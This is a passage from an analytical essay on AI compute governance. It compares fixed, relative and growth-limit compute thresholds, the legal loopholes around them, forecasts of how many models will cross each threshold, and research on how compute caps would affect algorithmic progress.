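Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because it compares models by size rather than training compute. At six operations per parameter for each word fragment, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments takes 7.2×10^23 operations. Training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion fragments takes 4.2×10^23. The smaller model used more compute, so a regulator who counted operations would not be surprised that it performed better.

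Hooker's complaints about measurement were more practical. The rules of the time didn't explain how to count compute for a model assembled from several separately trained ones, or for a product that runs several models in sequence. The American order's lower threshold for biology applied to models trained primarily on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping them below half of the training data. One biological model had already exceeded that threshold sixfold without appearing much more dangerous than its predecessors.

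Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised relevant problems but had misunderstood what thresholds were for and described the existing laws inaccurately. They agreed that compute is a crude measure of risk. But a filter can tolerate errors if a later test corrects them, and both the American and European rules mostly used compute to decide whom to question and test. They also thought exact rules for counting compute mattered little while training compute was growing about fourfold a year, because a developer close to a threshold would soon be well past it.

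That answer works well for models the filter catches by mistake, but much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach the tests. Hooker's criticism, like Newsom's, is a stronger objection to a growth limit than to a threshold, because a growth limit has no later test to correct its errors.

Hooker also proposed a threshold rather than a growth limit. It would be dynamic, directing scrutiny each year to the top 5 to 10% of models on an index combining compute with other measures. The EU defines the risk of poverty in a similar way, as an income below 60% of the median. Heim and Koessler also discussed a threshold that would move automatically with the largest training run. Both thresholds would be relative, and neither would restrain growth. Hooker, the leading critic of fixed thresholds, and Heim and Koessler, two of their main defenders, disagreed about how to choose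 models for scrutiny and did not debate a limit on growth.

### Four legal loopholes

A company can also build a more capable model while staying below a threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined four ways to do this under the American order, the AI Act and SB 1047.

| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair |
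|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Depends on the model | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse | Trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's output | Up to about tenfold | Cover the student if the teacher is covered, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Model expansion | Adds untrained parameters to a trained model | 20 to 76% | Lower the American threshold to 5×10^25, or even 2×10^25 |
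| Extra inference | Spends more computation on each answer | About a hundredfold, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer | Add the equivalent training compute to the total |

The 15% figure for fine-tuning comes from scaling laws. About 14.4% more compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from random variation. Suppose a company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with 2×10^25. The fine-tuning is 22% of the original compute, so it would count, and the total of 1.1×10^26 would cross the American threshold. Ordinary fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, so it would not count. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft would have dealt with this loophole more simply, by defining training to include fine-tuning.

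Model reuse is harder to police. A company could train a very large teacher model and release only a smaller student model trained on its answers. The American order would have covered the teacher because it applied to development. The AI Act mostly covers models on the market, so an unreleased teacher could escape it. The law firm Fenwick points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the student might still be covered, because the Act also lets officials classify models by their capabilities.

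A company can make up for using less compute in training by using more when the model runs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, on general tasks, a model trained with 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used a thousand times more computation on each answer. They acknowledge that this may be too expensive to offer to millions of customers. A company might still find it worthwhile for its own research.

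Their fixes would close real gaps, but some assume the largest reported compute savings from distillation (training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's output). In one set of results that they plot, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving rather than a tenfold one. At that rate, lowering the threshold tenfold for every student would cover many fairly weak models. The fixes would also lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive as a measure, because a regulator can check chip-hours from outside but needs inside information to learn whether a model had a teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats distillation, fine-tuning and inference as ways around compute thresholds.

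Companies would try much harder to exploit the same four gaps under a growth limit than under a reporting rule. Instead of avoiding some paperwork, a company that used a loophole would get a better model than its competitors could legally build.

### What a growth limit needs

The 2023 order needed a numerical threshold, a way to count operations and somewhere to send the report. A growth limit needs all three and several other things.

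A limit on compute growth needs a starting point and a rate. If the limit starts from the largest training run on the day it becomes law, companies have a reason to rush through a huge run first. If it starts from an earlier date, some companies may already be over the limit. Officials would also need to know the size of the starting run accurately, since every later limit would be a multiple of it. If the limit allowed compute to double each year, an outside estimate that was off by a factor of two would be off by a full year's growth.

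The period over which growth is measured also matters. If a limit let companies double the size of their training runs each calendar year, a company could complete a run of 10^27 operations in December and another of 2×10^27 a few weeks later. A rolling twelve-month period would prevent this, but officials would still have to decide whether a nine-month run counts when it starts or when it ends, and whether companies could save unused growth. If they could, a company that skipped one year could quadruple the size of its runs in the next.

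A limit on each company's compute growth would also require a record of every company's largest training run, however small, whereas a reporting threshold can ignore everything below it. The record would have to follow a model through fine-tuning and expansion, or a developer could assemble a forbidden model from several permitted runs. Existing proposals to monitor cloud computing don't go that far. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that SB 1047 and the Commerce Department's proposal limited their customer checks to users above a compute threshold, because checking everyone would be very burdensome. A company that split its work among several cloud providers might stay below the threshold at each.

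*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes what stronger monitoring might involve. Auditors would receive anonymized usage reports from the largest data centers and could inspect the chips. They might also send coded challenges to chips at random. A chip that failed to respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

Transformer argued that secret frontier training runs were extremely unlikely, because a company would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government with a good chance of being caught. That argument is convincing for a reporting rule, which gives a company little reason to hide a run, but less convincing for a growth limit, which gives it a much stronger reason.

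To enforce a growth limit, a regulator would also need the power to refuse permission for training runs. In Belfield's plan, companies would first have to notify the regulator, later assess risk, and then, perhaps, obtain approval before training, as companies already do for rocket launches. Officials could halt runs that broke the rules and keep companies that refused oversight from accumulating advanced chips. Belfield would base approval on risk, but a growth limit would need the same permits and sanctions.

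Finally, a growth limit has to work across borders. A reporting threshold in one country gives that country's government useful information whatever other governments do. If only one country limits growth, its companies may train models elsewhere and foreign rivals can catch up. Belfield proposes an international agency to check national rules, with access to advanced chips reserved for countries that comply. The concentrated supply chain for AI chips makes this more plausible. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, while the nuclear goods that governments already control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each.

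### Three companies under a twofold limit

A growth limit must also divide the permitted growth among companies. Suppose the largest runs so far used 5×10^26 operations at company A, 2×10^26 at company B and 5×10^25 at company C, and a new law lets compute double each year. The doubling could be measured from each company's own largest run or from the largest run by any company.

| Company | Best run so far (FLOP) | Next year, if each company may double | Next year, if the frontier may double |
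|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5×10^26 | 1×10^27 | 1×10^27 |
| B | 2×10^26 | 4×10^26 | 1×10^27 |
| C | 5×10^25 | 1×10^26 | 1×10^27 |
| Sum of the three | 7.5×10^26 | 1.5×10^27 | 3×10^27 |

If the limit applies to each company, it keeps their ranking in compute the same. Company C needs 3.3 years to reach the size of A's best run today, and by then A can train a model ten times larger. C cannot close the gap in compute, however much money or skill it has. A newcomer has no earlier run to double, so the law would need a minimum allowance for new companies. Competition authorities would have good reason to object to a rule that guaranteed the leader's position.

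If the limit applies to the frontier, all three companies may train with up to 10^27 operations. If they have the chips, A can double its largest run, B can increase its own fivefold and C twentyfold. The sum of the three runs could quadruple under a law that seems to permit only doubling. But no one may train a model more than twice as large as the previous largest, and that restriction matters most if the main worry is what models of unprecedented size might do. This version is also much easier to administer.

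Companies could also trade allowances, as they do with carbon emissions, but this would be a problem for a growth limit. If B and C sold A their shares of the 1.5×10^27 operations allowed under the company-by-company rule, A could use the full amount in one run three times as large as its last.

A limit of 10^27 operations would restrict training in practice. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that a single site in Abilene, Texas, would have enough chips in 2026 to train a model using about 4×10^27 operations.

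Better methods complicate all these versions. Suppose that over the same year researchers learn to get the same performance from a third of the compute. Company A's run of 10^27 is then equivalent to 3×10^27 with the old methods, so its effective compute has grown sixfold. Company C's could grow sixtyfold under the frontier rule. To hold its effective growth to a factor of two, Company A would have to cut its next run to about 3.3×10^26, a third less than it has already used.

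How fast methods improve is an empirical question, but some forecasts go far beyond threefold. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess of a millionfold increase in effective compute in the first year after AI fully automates AI research. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* suggests that software improvements alone could eventually multiply effective compute by about a trillion. Both numbers are very speculative, but if either is roughly right, a limit on raw compute would do little when its supporters most wanted it to work.

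### A growth limit proposed in 2023

At least one person had proposed a numerical growth limit before any of the three governments chose a threshold. Nardo (2023) published *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* on an online forum in March 2023, the month of the pause letter. An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so the target would let the largest permitted run grow by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year, doubling every 18 months. Nardo credited the figure to Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI.

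Nardo modeled the proposal on the international goal of keeping global warming below 2°C. Nardo left out any policy for reaching the target so that people who disagreed about policy could still support it. The proposal did address several of the requirements above. It set the starting point at 10^24 operations on January 1, 2022, more than a year in the past, so that nobody could gain by delaying negotiations. It counted a base model's compute toward the total for any model built from it. If a new method cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by some factor, the proposal would multiply the counted compute of models trained with that method by the same factor.

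The early starting point made the target very strict. The largest permitted run would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in January 2027 and the American threshold of 10^26 in 2032. Using an estimate of 2.8×10^25 operations for GPT-4, Nardo calculated that OpenAI would have had to wait until March 2029 to release it. With the lower estimate of 2.1×10^25, the date would be August 2028. A model as large as Grok 4 would not be permitted until about mid-2035.

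One reader objected that every company without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Nardo answered that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty had worked even though it let some countries keep their weapons. The reader replied that those countries had the power to enforce the treaty, and GPT-4 gave OpenAI no such power. The objection seems politically right to me, though a later start would have answered much of it.

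The proposal would have been much less restrictive if it had started later. If the limit had started at GPT-4's roughly 2×10^25 operations in March 2023 and grown at the same rate, it would have allowed about 1.1×10^26 by December 2026.

### The overhang objection

If a law limits the size of training runs while companies keep buying chips, unused computing capacity builds up, which AI researchers call a compute overhang. When the law lapses, or someone breaks it, the next run can be far larger than any before it. If a law limited growth in training compute to twofold a year but companies kept buying enough chips for 4.5-fold growth, after five years a single run could use 58 times as much compute as the law allowed. Without the law, a 58-fold increase would have taken about 2.7 years, and people would have had smaller models to study along the way.

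One answer is to set the limit close to the rate at which hardware improves. Readers of Nardo's post discussed a limit slightly faster than Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Moore's law amounts to growth of about 1.4-fold a year, so 1.58-fold a year already exceeds it. Under such a limit, a company with a steady budget would never accumulate more computing power than it could legally use.

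But AI companies don't have steady budgets. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, mostly because companies buy more chips. If that continued under a limit of 1.58-fold a year, over five years the stock would grow about 39 times as much as the largest legal run. A limit of 3.3 would keep the gap from widening, but it would only modestly slow the growth of frontier runs, which has recently been fivefold a year. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for bigger runs, which would shrink the overhang. But they would still want chips to serve customers, and many of those chips could also train models.

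Correcting for better methods makes the problem worse. If methods improve threefold in a year, Nardo's counting rule would cut the raw operations allowed in the largest run by almost half, while hardware kept improving. A limit can keep pace with hardware if it applies to raw compute, or with methods if it applies to effective compute, but at these rates no single limit can do both.

The overhang is a serious reason to plan how a limit would end, but a weaker reason never to start one, since the extra years might produce better safety methods or stronger institutions. The objection is most persuasive against a short or fragile limit, which could end in a sudden jump with little progress made during the delay.

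### Design options from 2026

Recent proposals to slow AI development have moved away from the size of the largest run. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, by a group that forecasts AI progress, sets out four options for the American government:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers
- minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave 5% for improving models
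- a rule that companies may use an AI model in their AI research only if its training finished at least nine months earlier
- a maximum level of risk, perhaps a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by independent assessors

None of these is a yearly limit on the growth of training compute. The compute shares come closest, and they avoid some of the problems with such a limit. A company with no record of large runs gets the same percentages as the market leader, so officials need no baseline. Unlike a limit on the largest run, the shares also cover the experiments that lead to better methods. Auditors working inside each company would check how it used its compute, and officials would adjust the shares according to measured capabilities.

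A fixed share does not limit growth by itself. Suppose a company now uses half its compute for research to improve models, and the law cuts that share to 5%. If the company's total compute grows 3.3-fold a year, its research compute will return to its old level in just under two years. Officials would have to keep reducing the share to hold research compute down.

AI Futures Project prefers a maximum level of risk if regulators can make it work, because it would slow companies only when slowing reduces danger. But the group concedes that assessors could be wrong, that companies would press them for favorable answers, and that a government could use their judgments to punish a company it disliked. Compute shares apply equally to everyone and leave less room for abuse. Koessler and colleagues' preference for better measures of risk tends to obscure this advantage of simple numbers.

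The group also describes unused compute as "dry tinder" that could feed very rapid progress if an international agreement collapsed. It estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States alone stopped AI development altogether, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models. A domestic limit could therefore provide about a year of extra time, and an international one perhaps decades.

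### How much harder a growth limit would be

Most of these difficulties would probably make a growth limit imperfect, but they don't rule one out. Governments already choose baselines and divide allowances for fish catches and carbon emissions, usually after long arguments. The simplest growth limit would avoid much of that work. A law could prohibit training runs above 10^26 operations in 2024 and double the limit every January. It would need no company records or individual allowances, and officials could count operations the same way they would for a reporting threshold. Belfield expected that officials would need to watch only five to ten companies. Such a law would have delayed a model the size of Grok-3 from 2025 to 2027.

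A limit on compute growth would slow the growth of effective compute even if methods kept improving. If methods become three times as efficient each year and compute grows 4.5-fold a year, effective compute, the product of the two, grows about 2,460-fold in three years. If compute only doubles each year, effective compute grows 216-fold, which is still very fast but about one-eleventh as much. A sudden burst of automated research could outweigh the limit's effect, and loopholes would weaken it further.

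The need for permits, inspectors and foreign cooperation is the more serious obstacle. The October 2023 executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin collecting reports, and the department had no system for approving training runs. A growth limit in the order would therefore have been impractical even if a suitable law had authorized it. Legislators in Brussels and Sacramento had more time. California's SB 1047 already required developers to determine whether a run would exceed 10^26 operations, and it let courts order them to stop violations. Adding a ceiling that rose every year would have been a fairly small technical change.

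## What measurements show about fixed lines and capped compute

The drafters of all three rules allowed for the threshold to be changed later, because one that covers only the largest models when it is set will cover many ordinary models a few years later. Researchers have since estimated how quickly that happens. They have also measured how fast better methods reduce the compute a model needs, and one study has examined how a strict compute limit would have affected research.

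### Forecasts of how many models will cross

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that about 165 models will have exceeded the European threshold by the end of 2028 (median, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306). For the American threshold of 10^26, the median forecast is 81 models, with a 90% interval of 45 to 148.

They used 296 models from Epoch AI's database, released between 2017 and 2023. They first projected the total compute the world would use for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. That figure is a weighted average of a detailed forecast (3.4-fold) and the historical rate (6.3-fold), with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They then assumed developers would use 40% of total compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest would go to serving customers, running experiments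 and other uses.

The last step was to divide the training compute among models of different sizes, a division that has been surprisingly regular in the past. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute, and those in the next tenfold band down used about 9%. The count depends heavily on the largest run's share of the year's training compute. If that share is half, at most two developers can train at that scale, but if it is a twentieth, up to 20 can. Kumar and Manning varied the share between those values and ran their model 1,000 times.

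Epoch AI made its own projection a month later using a different method. It estimated the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time, then used the historical pattern to estimate the smaller models.

| Models counted | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, Kumar and Manning | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
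| Above 10^26, Kumar and Manning | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^26, Epoch AI, median | 10 | 30 | 80 | Not given; over 200 a year later |
| New that year and within a factor of ten of the largest run, Kumar and Manning | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Epoch AI's count rises faster, but its uncertainty is also large. If investment stalls and only one or two companies keep scaling, it expects 61 models above 10^26 by 2030. If investors come to believe AI will soon automate much of the economy, it expects 528. Both teams expect each year to add more models than the one before, though percentage growth slows. Kumar and Manning's median count of models above 10^25 nearly doubles in 2025 but grows by only 41% in 2028.

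When Kumar and Manning ran their model on 2020 to 2023, all the real counts fell inside its 90% intervals. They had used data from the same years to set up the model, which weakens this as evidence of its accuracy. Some intervals were also very wide. For example, the database had 54 models above 10^23 at the end of 2023, and the interval ran from 36 to 128.

### What a relative threshold would catch

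The last row of the table shows that a relative threshold would cover nearly the same number of new models each year. If regulators covered every new model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far, they would have about 15 to deal with each year, and an agency could plan its staffing around that.

Real counts were less steady, at 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. For 2024 the model gives 31, because Kumar and Manning set that year's largest run at the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which is slightly less than Google had used for Gemini Ultra the year before. When the largest training run stops growing, other developers catch up and a relative threshold covers more of their models.

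A relative threshold also releases models from oversight as the frontier advances. In Epoch AI's data, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 operations, so a threshold at a tenth of that would now be 5×10^25. If someone trained a model with 10^28 operations in 2028, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a new model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would be exempt. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice depends partly on where the risk comes from. A moving threshold makes sense if a model is dangerous because it is ahead of everything else and society hasn't had time to adapt. But a model that is dangerous because it can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous after larger models have come out.

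### How the forecasts have fared

Epoch AI projected in an early extrapolation that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 if training compute grew fourfold a year. Grok-3, the first known model to do so, came out in February 2025, a couple of months later than projected.

The more recent forecasts are harder to score because developers disclose less than they used to. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's public list of models above 10^25 has 33 entries, the newest from about May 2025. It also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. Kumar and Manning had reported about 24 models at the end of 2024 and 30 in April 2025. By May, the count was above the bottom of their range for December, and a similar pace for the rest of the year would have brought it close to their median of 45.

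The count of models above 10^26 looks low by comparison. Only Grok-3, Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 have public estimates that high. Epoch AI puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5×10^26 but labels that estimate speculative. A count of three is at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 and well short of Epoch AI's figure of ten.

There seems to be no usable public count of models for 2026, so nobody outside the companies can check the forecasts of 77 models above 10^25 operations and 24 or 30 above 10^26. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025. The true numbers are probably much higher than the known ones, because computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million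 Nvidia H100 chips. At the chip speed in the EU's worked example, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 38 hours.

Even the older counts are uncertain. Epoch AI has a compute figure for 25 of its 33 models, and 12 of those figures are no higher than 2.2×10^25, so a modest error could move many of them below the European threshold. In its wider database, Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident" if it is accurate within a factor of three and "speculative" if it could be off by a factor of 30. A government with access to company records would have much more accurate figures, which is one of the stronger arguments for a reporting requirement.

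### Clark's prediction about the European threshold

In March 2024, Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out what it would cost to reach each threshold. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which the European rules would cover. He assumed Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at 40% of their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a fast and less precise way of calculating. A run of 10^26 operations would then take 34.7 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. He added half again for bugs and failed hardware:

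| Threshold | Chip-hours | Cost if nothing goes wrong | Cost with an allowance for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 3.47 million | $6.9 million | $10.4 million |
| 10^26 (US) | 34.7 million | $69 million | $104 million |

The cost depends somewhat on the assumptions. Clark estimated $119 million for 10^26 operations on the older A100 chips, without allowing for failures. With the slower arithmetic in the EU's example, the H100 run would take about 57 million chip-hours and cost $114 million.

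Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, but many had spent more than $10 million. He guessed that France's Mistral had spent that much on its Mistral Large model. He therefore predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had expected.

He was right about the models. Only four known models were above 10^25 at the end of 2023, when negotiators settled on the figure, and there were 33 within a year and a half. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1×10^25 for Mistral Large also narrowly supports the guess about Mistral.

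The prediction about companies has been less accurate. The 33 models come from about 12 developers, including several, such as Huawei, ByteDance and Saudi Aramco, whose models may not be on sale in Europe. That is more than the handful the Commission described when it explained the threshold, but not far more. It is also within the range of 5 to 15 providers that the independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice, wrote in July 2025 that they had assumed. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, states that most of the relevant providers have signed the code, but doesn't give a number.

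Most models above the threshold so far have come from the same few companies. The code's drafters were still worried because they had seen estimates that hundreds of models would cross it within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier for providers to contest the presumption, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The news agency Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026. Kumar and Manning's medians imply about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, or almost one a week. Forty people could probably read the paperwork for that many models, but they couldn't test each one thoroughly.

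Reaching the thresholds has also become cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys in new AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If rental prices had fallen to match, Clark's $10.4 million would be about $3.5 million by now. They haven't fallen that far, because demand for chips is so strong that hourly prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Still, even $10 million was never much of a barrier to a well-funded start-up.

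### Better methods and an unchanged number

More models cross a fixed threshold as developers use more training compute, but better methods also let capable models stay under it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the common estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. The exact rate is unknown, and Epoch AI's 2025 review of the evidence found estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year.

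The difference matters. Consider a level of performance that required 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden signed his order:

| Yearly improvement in methods | Compute needed for the same performance in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 1.7×10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3.7×10^24 |
| 5.3-fold | 6.7×10^23 |

At the slowest rate, a developer could match the performance with a sixth of the compute and still be above the European threshold. At the threefold rate, the model would be below both thresholds, and at the fastest rate it would be far below them. These rates are averages across many tasks, so they don't show when a particular dangerous skill can be reached with little compute. But a government that chose 10^26 because it worried about what a model trained with that much compute could do would have good reason to lower the threshold every year.

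Regulators would have to lower the threshold to cover capable smaller models, but raise it to keep the number of covered models small. The AI Act's drafters foresaw both pressures, but no single number can satisfy both. Regulators could instead use a high compute threshold for frontier models and capability tests for smaller ones. EU law formally allows something like this, since the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk.

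### Reasoning models and inference compute

A second change in methods affects what a compute threshold measures. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first of what developers call reasoning models. To make one, developers start with a model already trained on a large body of text and give it problems with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming tasks. Training then strengthens whatever led to correct answers, a process called reinforcement learning. The resulting model writes out its working at length before it answers. This requires inference compute, the computation a model uses after training, and using more of it usually produces better answers.

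Progress sped up after this. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On this index, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. The largest publicly known training run grew by less than a tenth between Grok-3 and Grok 4, and no larger one has become known since. Undisclosed runs may account for some of the gain, so the gap between 14 and 6 points isn't an exact measure of the effect of reasoning. But the gap is hard to explain without a large contribution from the new methods.

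*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argues that regulators had come to depend on pretraining without quite noticing. Pretraining is the first long run through a large body of text, and for years it was the main source of improvement in AI models. Caputo thought developers were approaching a limit on useful text. One estimate put the world's total stock at about 300 trillion word fragments, and leading models were already using around 15 trillion. If developers moved to other methods, he wrote, the rules would stop fitting the technology just as the risks grew.

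The EU's rules count reinforcement learning toward a model's total training compute, so a developer who uses ten times as much compute for it will reach the threshold sooner. Inference compute is excluded, so a model trained with 8×10^24 operations remains below the threshold however much compute is used to run it on each problem.

Training compute is also harder for outsiders to check for reasoning models. Epoch AI doesn't estimate it from their benchmark scores, because extra computation when answering raises the scores. It lists o1 and o3 as above 10^25 FLOP but doesn't give a specific estimate for either.

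Inference is also getting more efficient. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, but none of this growth brings any model closer to a threshold.

Caputo's industry forecast has held up less well. He expected many more companies to reach the frontier once pretraining mattered less, which would have left regulators with a more scattered set of developers to watch. But reasoning models also need huge amounts of compute, both for experiments and to serve customers. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and data centers between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the leading companies'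 share of the world's AI compute was growing. Regulators can still identify which companies to watch by their total computing power, although the amount used to train a single model has become a poorer guide to what that model can do.

### Innovation under a strict compute cap

If better methods keep reducing the need for compute, a limit on compute will become less effective unless it also slows the search for better methods. That search also needs compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to find out how much it needs.

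He catalogued 36 innovations that developers had used to pretrain two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Where there was enough information, he estimated the total operations used in the original paper's experiments and the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4×10^19 operations on one machine with eight chips, less than a millionth of the American threshold. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could test without training a full model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, which spreads a model's training across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

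Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various compute caps. If each researcher or company had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, about half would still have been possible. A cap of eight H100 chips gave about the same result. He concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He had no obvious reason to want that result, since he also thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed for safety.

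The share of innovations a cap blocks doesn't directly show how much it would slow progress. Suppose all the innovations contribute equally and a cap blocks half of them. Progress of threefold a year would fall to about 1.7-fold, the square root of three. Over five years, methods would improve about 16-fold instead of 243-fold. This is only an illustration, because Barnett didn't measure how much each innovation contributed, and a few surely mattered far more than the rest.

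The study's other limits could make it understate or overstate how restrictive caps would be. Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, leaving out failed attempts, earlier work and later tests at larger scale. Including them would make caps look more restrictive. But researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, and might turn to ideas that need less of it. The data also exclude reinforcement learning and the private work of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where much recent progress has happened.

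Among new methods that needed significant compute, total operations rose about 2.5-fold a year and hardware about 2.1-fold. If that continues, the typical new method in 2028 will need around 10^24 operations and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. A cap near that level might slow research then, although it would not have affected most of the methods in the study.

Barnett tested fixed caps on the total compute a researcher or company may use, whereas the proposed growth limits apply to training runs. A limit that started at 2×10^25 operations and doubled each year would not affect any experiment in the catalog, because each one used far less. It would slow the growth of the largest models but barely affect the search for better methods. To slow that search as well, a government would have to cap each company's total computing power at a level low enough to interfere with experiments.

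### How much a growth limit would still restrain

A growth limit's effect also depends on how fast developers would scale without it, and that pace may be changing. Epoch AI's long-run trend for frontier training is still fivefold a year. But a limit of doubling each year, starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, would allow about 1.6×10^27 operations by December 2026. Colossus 2 could finish a run of that size in about 26 days, yet no publicly known model comes near it. Either companies have trained much larger models in private, or the limit would not yet have stopped anyone.

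Leading AI companies' compute growth will probably slow within a few years in any case. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. That was possible because OpenAI and Anthropic together used just 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with a 20% share keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

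This changes what a limit of twofold growth a year would achieve. If developers would otherwise scale compute 4.5-fold a year, the limit would make the largest run 58 times smaller after five years. If they would otherwise scale it 2.5-fold, the largest run would be about three times smaller. Because the limit restricts developers more when compute is growing faster, the case for it was stronger in 2023, when growth was fastest and nobody had much practice in measuring compute.

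Officials could now better measure companies' total computing power. Since September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has given estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference together. Gigawatt-scale data centers take about two years to build, so regulators would have plenty of warning. Regulators therefore have a better basis for limiting companies' total computing power than for limiting the largest run, which outsiders can no longer see.

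### Which rules the findings count against

The rising model count is a problem only for a fixed threshold that nobody updates. A relative threshold avoids it by design, and a growth limit would too, since officials would mainly have to watch models close to the current maximum. There might be more of these than Kumar and Manning's figure of 15 a year, because companies that wanted to go further would all stop just below the limit. Clark's prediction concerns the same problem, which raising the threshold would fix.

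Algorithmic progress weakens every rule that counts raw operations, but the effect depends on the rule's purpose. A reporting threshold fails when a dangerous model uses too little compute to trigger it, while a growth limit still slows the largest models, even though they improve faster than the compute figures suggest. Barnett's results weaken the case for limiting compute to stop methods from improving, but not the case for using compute to decide which developers should file a report, because reports aren't meant to slow research.

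Inference compute weakens any rule that applies only to training compute, whether the number in the rule is fixed, relative or growing by law. A limit on total computing power would cover inference, but it would also restrict ordinary service to customers. As with the other loopholes, companies would have more to gain from using this loophole under a growth limit than under a threshold.

The measurements are therefore good reasons for governments to update their thresholds and add capability tests. They are much weaker reasons to replace the thresholds with a limit on the growth of training compute, which would solve the problem of an outdated number but still miss capability gains from better methods and inference.

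## Where governments did restrict computing power

A limit on the growth of training compute would have been hard to administer and easy to evade, but governments have limited computing power in other settings. The United States has restricted foreign purchases of fast computers since the Cold War. In January 2025 it went further and set a schedule for how many AI chips certain foreign companies could own each quarter. Singapore, Ireland and New York have restricted new data centers. None of these measures limited the size of the models a company could train in its own country, but some were close in form to a growth limit.

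### Export thresholds for fast computers

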